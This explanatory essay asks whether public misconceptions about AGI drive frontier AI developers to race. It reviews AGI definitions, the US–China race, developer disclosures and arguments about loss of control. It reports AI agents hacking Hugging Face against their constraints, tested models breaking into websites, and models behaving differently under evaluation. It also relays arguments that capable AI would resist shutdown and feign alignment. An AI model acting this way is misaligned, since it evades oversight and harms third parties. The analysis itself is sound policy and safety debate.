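# Public understanding of AI risk and the pressure on developers to move fast

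## How beliefs about AI could affect how fast it is built

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and release new ones every few months. In September 2026 the heads of two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a slower pace, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Many people think the companies hurry because customers, investors, voters and officials misunderstand the AI that the companies want to build, and so reward whoever builds it soonest. If so, better public understanding would relieve some of the pressure. Otherwise, the companies would go just as fast even if the public were perfectly informed, and anyone who wants them to slow down would need another remedy.

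### AGI and other terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though other definitions are in use. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, reads this as describing a machine that replaces workers outright. The usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and implies wide application across society, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term's popularity hides such differences, because people who use it assume they agree on a goal.

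How people define AGI can change what they want done about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises at RAND, a US research institute, in which participants had to recommend a government response to AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them thought AGI was.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Companies most often discuss reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human help.

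A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. California's law SB 53 defines it as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

In a race dynamic, each developer or state goes faster, or spends less on safety, because it expects its rivals to do so. A company that hurries only to earn revenue sooner is not in a race dynamic, because its haste does not depend on what it expects rivals to do.

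Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. Since then, AI models being tested have hacked companies and broken into government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

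### What moving fast consists of

A developer that wants to move fast can start larger training runs sooner, cut pre-release testing, or put less of its effort into safety.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. For the most capable models, it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. The developer decides when to start a run and how much computing power to give it, and can also stop it. In August 2026, OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

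Between training and release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards. This takes longer as models get better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them. Anthropic conceded in its October 2026 prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before a public share sale, that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

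The share of effort that goes to safety is harder to see from outside. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI, according to the company's own disclosure. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. One week at one company is weak evidence about the industry. Anthropic also said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated their pace, which suggests that what rivals do affects how it divides its resources.

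### From a belief to a faster release

The claim that misunderstanding speeds up AI is a claim about cause and effect. For any particular belief, four things have to happen in turn:

1. An audience holds the belief.
2. The audience acts on it, by buying, investing, voting or legislating.
3. The act raises a developer's cost of waiting.
4. The developer gives up time or safety.

Customer demand gives Anthropic a reason to release models quickly. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization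 risks*. If Anthropic delayed a finished model by three months for extra testing, it would lose much of the period in which that model earns the most. This pressure doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, since customers who switch to a better model may understand what they are buying.

Any step in this chain can fail. First, the audience may not believe what it hears. In 2017 Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official came to see the warning as a sales pitch, according to Transformer.

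People may also hold a belief without acting on it. A voter can tell a pollster that AI frightens her and then choose a candidate on the cost of living. For her, AI has low salience, meaning that it carries little weight when she votes or acts. Officials face other obstacles. In the RAND exercises, participants who thought that whoever got AGI first would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, but the government would have had to bypass its usual processes to carry it out.

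Some actions don't change how much a developer loses by waiting. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his review of the company's prospectus, that the founders collectively vote a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. A shareholder who wants faster releases can sell, but can't outvote the founders on those matters or soon leave the company short of money. The founders are still constrained, because since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to at least $417 billion in rent for chips and servers, which it owes even if its sales fall.

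If the public grew more afraid of AI, it could also slow developers down in two ways. Local anger about data centres can limit a developer's access to electricity and water, a risk Anthropic disclosed to investors, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also warned them that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

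A developer under pressure to move fast may still decide to delay. The Los Angeles Times reported that in late September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, and that Altman signalled the company would not go ahead with its own stock market listing for now. Anthropic, by contrast, released a new version of its Opus model that month, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

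If developers and governments are driven by their own beliefs about AI, correcting those of their customers or voters may do very little to slow a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the race begins because the parties themselves place enormous value on getting to superintelligence first. The paper argues that a race would shorten the time available for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and would draw money and attention away from safety research.

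### Three kinds of alleged misconception

Critics use "misconception" for errors of fact, disputed forecasts, and errors about what other people believe. Evidence can settle some of these now, but others only later, if at all.

One error of fact is the belief that engineers write an AI model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the model, and developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that results. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

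People can also be wrong about what rivals are doing. Many in Washington assume that the Chinese state is racing towards AGI, yet China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and its latest Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring "development paths" towards it, according to Transformer. Chinese and US companies also differ in their spending. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, compared with roughly $80 billion of capital spending by Microsoft in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. This is evidence against a state crash programme, but Chinese competitors do exist, since several Chinese companies say that they want to build AGI.

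Forecasts differ on when AGI will come and whether people will be able to control it. Many leaders of AI companies expect it soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". One of these views will turn out to be mistaken, but calling either one a misconception today means taking a side in the dispute.

Some errors are about other people's beliefs, such as what voters want or what a rival fears and intends. These errors could matter because, according to a game-theoretic analysis from RAND, incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the parties can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other side knows it, and so on. Two governments could both be privately alarmed about loss of control and still race, because each believes the other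 is not alarmed. Public statements help create common knowledge. In July 2026 over a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Surveys can establish what voters want, but rivals' intentions are harder to establish because rivals have reasons to misstate them.

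A mistaken belief about a rival can also be self-fulfilling. If the United States speeds up because it wrongly thinks China is racing, China may start racing in response.

### One belief, three audiences

"Whoever builds AGI first will control it" combines several of these beliefs. According to Transformer, its adherents in US policy circles held that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Aguirre points out a further assumption, usually unstated, that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. The belief also assumes that there is a rival who wants the same dominance.

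Companies have used advertising to argue to the public that regulating AI would help China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Readers who believed the warning could therefore act on it by asking their representatives to oppose the bill. Without such a law, a developer that tests carefully spends time and money that its competitors can save by skipping the tests. The campaign is evidence of what its sponsors wanted people to believe, but polls are needed to establish whether it persuaded them.

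Among investors, the clearest case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake in the contest over AGI. He then launched a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. That money reaches developers indirectly and is small compared with what the industry spends. Most investors in AI companies don't need to believe that AGI will decide who dominates the world. According to Aguirre, the prospect of selling a substitute for human labour in a world economy of about $100 trillion is reason enough to invest.

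Policymakers have taken this belief furthest. In 2024, a congressional commission on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, one of several official endorsements of racing that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) explained the reasoning that American economic and military dominance will disappear if China gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Washington concluded that it should accelerate as much as possible at home and deny China chips and technology. These two policies may affect an American developer differently. Lighter regulation lets its domestic competitors move faster, while chip controls slow its Chinese rivals and so could mean it loses less by waiting. Officials under President Trump still spoke of a race, but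 several stopped defining victory as reaching AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined winning as the world running on American technology.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the debate over AGI strategy as polarized. People in the debate disagree about which beliefs are mistaken. Some think those racing to build AGI misjudge what they would gain, because an AGI that nobody can control would give its builder no lasting power. Others think the mistake is talking about AGI as imminent, which adds urgency to a goal too vague or distant to justify it. A more pessimistic view is that rivals would race even if they understood everything, since each would fear the consequences of stopping alone. Still others think developers are right to move fast and that fear of AI is misguided, because delay postpones the benefits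 of AI and may hand the lead to China.

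## The view that racers misjudge the prize

Companies and governments racing to build AGI expect the winner to own something valuable. Some critics think this expectation is their central mistake, and that the winner might not survive. Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), take the same view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to their publisher, Penguin, they call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

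### The argument

1. Racers expect to control what they build.
2. Nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers.
3. Haste makes it less likely that anyone will find out in time.
4. For each racer, winning is therefore nearly as bad as losing to a rival.
5. A racer who understood this would stop.

Racers' own plans show that they expect to control the AI they build. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes two examples. Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Both plans depend on the AI obeying the people who built it.

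Aguirre explains why he thinks it wouldn't in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay. Developers can train a model to say some things and avoid others. But they have no method, even in theory, to make it reliably care about what people want, and a model that doesn't care can act as if it does. Aguirre compares such a model to a psychopath who knows how he is supposed to behave. He also argues that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and prevent people from shutting it down. A system with the goal of making money, for example, will make more if nobody can turn it off.

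In another 2025 paper, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre says that people control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He expects people to fail to control a superintelligence, because it would be faster than they are and better at strategy.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions in advance and a mistake they didn't anticipate can destroy the craft. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear superintelligence generally believe that once someone activates one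 without having solved alignment, people can never regain control of it or change its goals.

Aguirre thinks people could lose control even of AI systems that follow instructions. A chief executive whose competitors let AI make faster and better decisions will have to do the same. As the AI's advice keeps turning out well, her job eventually becomes approving it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. Supporters of racing assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. For that to happen, AI would have to improve extremely fast, since rivals could match gradual progress or intervene to stop it. But very fast improvement leaves researchers little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker versions may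 fail. If the system escaped, it would also be stronger than every army, including its builder's. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely such an escape is.

Even a winner that controlled its AI might not keep the prize for long. It would have to stop everyone else from building the same thing, as Aguirre points out, and nuclear-armed rivals would expect this. They could try to steal the project or destroy it. According to Katzke and Futerman, good security wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals who couldn't keep pace by spying would have more reason to attack.

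If the United States won the race, one company, one project leader or a few security officials would control the AI, rather than the country as a whole. Whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

### How a race connects the dangers

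In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung say that racing carries three dangers: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether.

Fear of being overtaken makes war more likely. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A state falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. If a state believed a rival's AI had begun to improve itself explosively, it might attack before it was too late.

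The same fear pushes otherwise careful developers to cut corners, which makes loss of control more likely. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for China and the United States to work together on safety research. The least cautious competitor may then finish first. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

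Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment at the crucial moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. These are good reasons to doubt the plan, but they don't refute it completely. A developer that is three months ahead can test for three months without falling behind, which it couldn't do in a tie.

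### Is control out of reach?

The argument depends most on the claim that people can't control superintelligence, a claim many AI researchers reject. Yann LeCun, one of the best known, expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to develop with it. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate you, he says, your own AI assistant will block it the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, considers permanent control as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to keep the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, while it rewrote itself, and that they would get no second chance.

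Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared arguments like these from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each argument into its premises and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure. Other optimists and pessimists on the podcast also rarely disagreed about current facts. Guests on one podcast don't represent the whole field, but the finding suggests that the belief in control is a disputed forecast, and the evidence doesn't justify calling it a misconception.

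Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares, which places their book in a line of warnings that includes Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), also finds their thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. For example, if developers have years to practise on slightly weaker systems, the comparison with a Mars landing fits less well.

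Each side can cite the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke rules that were supposed to constrain them, as pessimists would expect. But OpenAI could still pause training afterwards, so that failure was recoverable. This doesn't show whether people could recover from the failure of a much more capable system.

### Would a racer who understood stop?

Even if control is impossible, a racer might gain nothing by stopping alone. If its rival builds the system anyway, the outcome is the same for everyone. Stopping helps only if it delays the rival or leads the rival to stop too.

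If control is difficult but possible, the choice depends on how bad a failure would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that Aguirre co-wrote, model two states that can each race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. Winning safely is worth 1 and catastrophe costs C. If the winner takes everything, a state does better to pause when:

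- its rival pauses and C ≥ L(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − s) − 1
- its rival races and C ≥ sL(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both states do the same thing, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and B measures how much racing helps a state against a rival that pauses. B is larger when states are surer of what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure, L is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The formulas then imply that a state should join a pause if catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, but should pause alone only if catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad.

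In the model, C measures how much worse human extinction is than losing safely to a rival, which is worth 0 when the winner takes everything. Many people would set C far above nine, but a leader who considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction would set it at 0, and in an even contest he would race whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a state that considers the two equally bad and builds superintelligence despite a 10% chance of losing control. They conclude that rivals would hold back if each trusted the other to do so, which is a weaker claim than that an informed racer would stop.

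The 15% is also only an estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Many researchers are worried, but they are far from agreeing that whoever wins the race will lose control.

### Leaders who warn and build

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept developing AI. If understanding the danger were enough to make a racer stop, one would expect them to have stopped first.

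One answer is that racers still misjudge the prize. According to Keep the Future Human, each racer is counting on being the best one to hold the power that AI will bring, and on keeping it. Such a leader can sign the warning sincerely, because the danger he has in mind is mostly that someone else will win.

At most one of these leaders can be the safest, so the others must be wrong about themselves. But a leader can think it matters who wins without expecting full control. Suppose he believes that someone will build superintelligence soon whatever he does, and that the chance of disaster is 20% if his company gets there first and 40% if a rival does. By his own estimates, he should keep going. He could be wrong about any of this, but he has taken the danger into account.

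The claim that each leader thinks himself the safest therefore explains how someone could warn about AI, build it and be mistaken about the prize, but it doesn't show that he is mistaken. To show that, Aguirre needs his argument's most disputed premise to be true, that control is impossible or nearly so. In that case a careful developer fails almost as surely as a careless one, and the 20% should be close to 100%.

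A better objection to the leader's reasoning, which holds even if control is merely difficult, is that he treats his rivals' recklessness as fixed. They are hurrying partly to beat his company, so he may be responsible for part of the 40%.

Some leaders may simply want the money or the power, as Aguirre suspects. We can't tell from their public statements, since a leader with any of these motives would have reason to describe himself as the responsible one.

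### Who needs persuading

If racers misjudge the prize, the people who most need to understand the prize are the heads of frontier developers and the officials who direct national policy, above all in the United States and China. Persuading only one country may not be enough, because a state willing to join a pause might not pause alone.

Aguirre wants governments to impose hard caps on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI, rather than relying on company leaders to change their minds. He thinks the main thing missing is the political and social will to do this, which he expects to come from a widespread realisation of what AGI would mean. The public is therefore important to his argument as a source of pressure on governments, but the argument doesn't require that a mistake by voters or customers started the race.

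People who want to slow AI down disagree about how to reach these audiences. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, incrementalists prefer a moderate message because it keeps academia, industry and government willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case plainly. Which approach makes more sense depends on whether company leaders and officials can be reasoned with or will stop only under public pressure.

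In either case, a warning would have to convince a leader that he wouldn't control superintelligence in order to change his mind. If he hears only that it would be immensely powerful, he has a reason to get it first.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders now take loss of control more seriously than before. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are weak evidence that leaders now doubt the value of the prize, because neither required any developer to pause, and even a government that expects to control AI would want to test it.

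Persuading policymakers that superintelligence is possible could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which leads them to neglect the risk of losing control but also makes them less likely to start a war over it. If they took it seriously, they might consider attacking a rival that seemed close to building it. Convincing them that nobody could control it wouldn't remove the temptation to attack, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them whoever built it.

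## The view that talk of imminent AGI is the error

Aguirre and Yudkowsky warn that AGI may come soon and escape its makers' control. Other critics of the race to build AGI think such warnings help drive the race. A chief executive who promises that AGI will cure diseases and a campaigner who fears it will kill everyone both say that an immensely powerful machine is close. An investor or government that believes either of them has a reason to hurry. These critics think it is a misconception that AGI is close, or that the term is definite enough for that claim to mean anything.

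The critics doubt different things. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, argued in 2025 that the mythology around AGI hides how shallow today's models are. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory without dismissing the field's real achievements. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, take a milder view. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, but over decades, and deny that any single invention will bring the change on suddenly.

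### A goal nobody can define

A 2007 book by the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term AGI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term for the title. He told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind and was thinking of a field of study rather than a thing to build.

Companies now say they are building AGI. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* points out that their definitions of it tend to suit their business arrangements. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed defining it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

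Officials are no more precise about what AGI means. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, traced the term's changing meaning in the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI. The first definition was AI that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better. It was weakened several times, until it meant systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that this final definition would also describe a calculator.

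Better drafting might not solve the problem. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan sort the existing definitions by what they measure, and find a flaw in each kind:

- Some measure AI's effect on the world, such as whether it outperforms people at most jobs. But that depends partly on what people permit. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on patients.
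- Some measure what goes on inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe.
- Most measure scores on tests. Developers can train a model to pass these without making it much use at work.

The two authors contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb had worked, and it changed the war at once. They expect that people will be able to recognize AGI's arrival only in retrospect, and that it will have no immediate effect.

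They expect this because the economic effects of a technology depend on how people reorganise their work around it. When electricity came to factories, owners first swapped the central steam engine for an electric one and gained little. They took 40 years to learn to carry power where they needed it and rearrange the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan told this story in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and said the equivalent stage for AI had hardly begun.

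### How AGI talk could speed developers up

The goal of AGI is so vague that nobody can show it has failed. In July 2025 Sam Altman compared OpenAI's work to the Manhattan Project, according to *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay. The next month the company released GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts. Heaven observed that they predicted a later date for AGI instead of doubting that it would come. People who fund AGI never get a signal to stop as clear as a failed drug trial.

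However, people with enough at stake can refuse to rely on the term "AGI". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to let OpenAI's board end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. In April 2026, the two companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to *Why there is no AGI* in the newsletter natlikethat.

Urgency is useful to companies that want money or exemptions. If AGI will soon solve humanity's hardest problems, almost any sacrifice to build it looks justified. According to AI Now, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate damage from data centres on these grounds. He argued that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so the best hope is to build AI that can solve it. Politicians make a similar case against regulation. According to Lawfare, Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that the way to beat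 China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules.

But Cruz's argument requires only a race with China, and would work just as well if the prize were market share. In AI Now's own historical example, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly because it feared that Japan would come to dominate AI. The programme did not meet its own goals. Washington panicked about an AI race long before anyone in government talked about AGI, so dropping the term may not prevent the panic.

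AI Now also says that the idea of AGI makes its development look inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will. This gives governments an excuse not to act on the harm existing AI does. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the decision to a few technologists. A company leader who keeps building because a rival would otherwise do it first reasons the same way.

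A person can think AGI is close without thinking it inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence may be near and want governments to stop it. If the belief that AGI is inevitable discourages governments from acting, Yudkowsky and Soares are opposing the harmful belief, even though they share the belief in AGI's power. It's also hard to tell how much either belief has changed what governments do. AI Now describes the Biden and Trump administrations as helping American AI firms through investment, executive action and a failure to regulate, but governments support promising industries for many reasons unrelated to beliefs about AGI.

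The last part of the argument is that talk of AGI misdirects attention. Salvaggio says that treating AGI as the goal lets people postpone decisions about a technology's purpose and values, in the hope that a general machine will sort them out later. AI Now thinks that this focus also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have asked for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. In stories about AGI transforming all work, these people are merely affected by the change, and AI researchers become the authorities on medicine and schooling. That is a plausible account of whom officials listen to, but a survey experiment by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about extinction did not make the public less worried about present harms.

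### Warnings as advertising

AI companies often combine warnings with promises. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (Clark 2026) that only hubris or insanity could make someone think building AI carries no risk, and then called building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, told Heaven that company leaders say AI is going to kill us, "but they're laughing while they say it".

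AI Now thinks that warnings about extinction have a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. It argues that the warnings describe a flawed technology as all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt it and supports the idea that the United States must keep it from China. The institute even says that those most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone.

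Its source for this is an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, about why he had come to fear AI. That isn't evidence about sales or investment. Altman has made a similar claim about Yudkowsky, saying he had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, but one rival's remark can't settle the matter either.

A warning's value as an advertisement probably depends on who hears it. An insurance company choosing software wants a tool that follows instructions, so it is unlikely to be attracted by a warning that the tool might escape. A defence ministry that fears a rival might be, because for its purposes a dangerous machine is a powerful one. An investor may ignore the danger and hear only that the product could do almost anything, while voters may hear a reason to regulate. The theory that warnings serve as advertising is therefore most convincing for competing governments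 and least convincing for ordinary customers.

Many people who warn about AI have little to sell. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. If his warning raised the company's value, he had given up his share of the gain. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000, when most people considered powerful AI science fiction and there was no AGI industry to promote. People like these can still gain readers, donations or influence, but that doesn't mean they are promoting companies such as OpenAI.

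Company leaders are harder to judge, because they profit if people believe their products are powerful. Actions that cost them money are better evidence of their sincerity than statements. OpenAI paused training and later held back a finished model, which a company using danger only as a sales pitch would not have done.

A warning may be accurate even if the person giving it profits from it. A firm that builds flood barriers gains when a town believes the river is rising, so the town should measure the river rather than take the firm's word for it. Similarly, an executive's financial interest should lower our trust in predictions that nobody outside the company can check, but it matters much less for test results that others can reproduce.

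Denying that AGI is near can be just as convenient as predicting it, though convenience doesn't make either view wrong. An official who wants light regulation can make the case for it more easily if the most dangerous systems are decades away. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, was working for an administration that opposed strict rules.

### How close is it?

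Critics of AGI talk have relied heavily on one survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 AI researchers for a report published in March 2025. According to Salvaggio, 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. AI Now adds that 84% thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI.

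These answers are now historical, and even at the time they addressed whether scaling would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher could have doubted that larger versions of the same models would be enough and still expected someone to find what was missing within five years. Salvaggio's title turns the researchers' doubts about scaling into the separate claim that AGI isn't imminent.

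Since then, AI has improved much faster than many sceptics expected. AI Now had listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the narrow tests that companies used to suggest AGI was close. The best model scored about 5% on its hardest tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Another test, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar environments that people can solve completely. The best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. By September Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

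It was a mistake to take the disappointment over GPT-5 as a sign that progress was ending. Narayanan and Kapoor warned their supporters against this in September 2025. In a guide to their thesis, they explained that they expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities keep improving rapidly.

Criticism of the term "AGI" itself has held up better. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, even though the model had solved most of the foundation's test. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recommends dropping the word and naming the milestone one means, such as the full automation of AI research.

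AI Now's complaint that the tests pose clear questions with known answers also still has merit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions whose answers human scientists had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit Narayanan's view that AI does best where answers are easy to check.

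Narayanan's team at Princeton has measured agents' reliability as well as their capability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks may always succeed at the same 70%, in which case a business can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail at any task three times in ten, without warning, which makes it almost useless for unsupervised work. Both kinds of agent get the same score on ordinary tests. According to Narayanan's keynote, accuracy rose sharply across models released over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why a model can score very well on a test and still leave most jobs unchanged.

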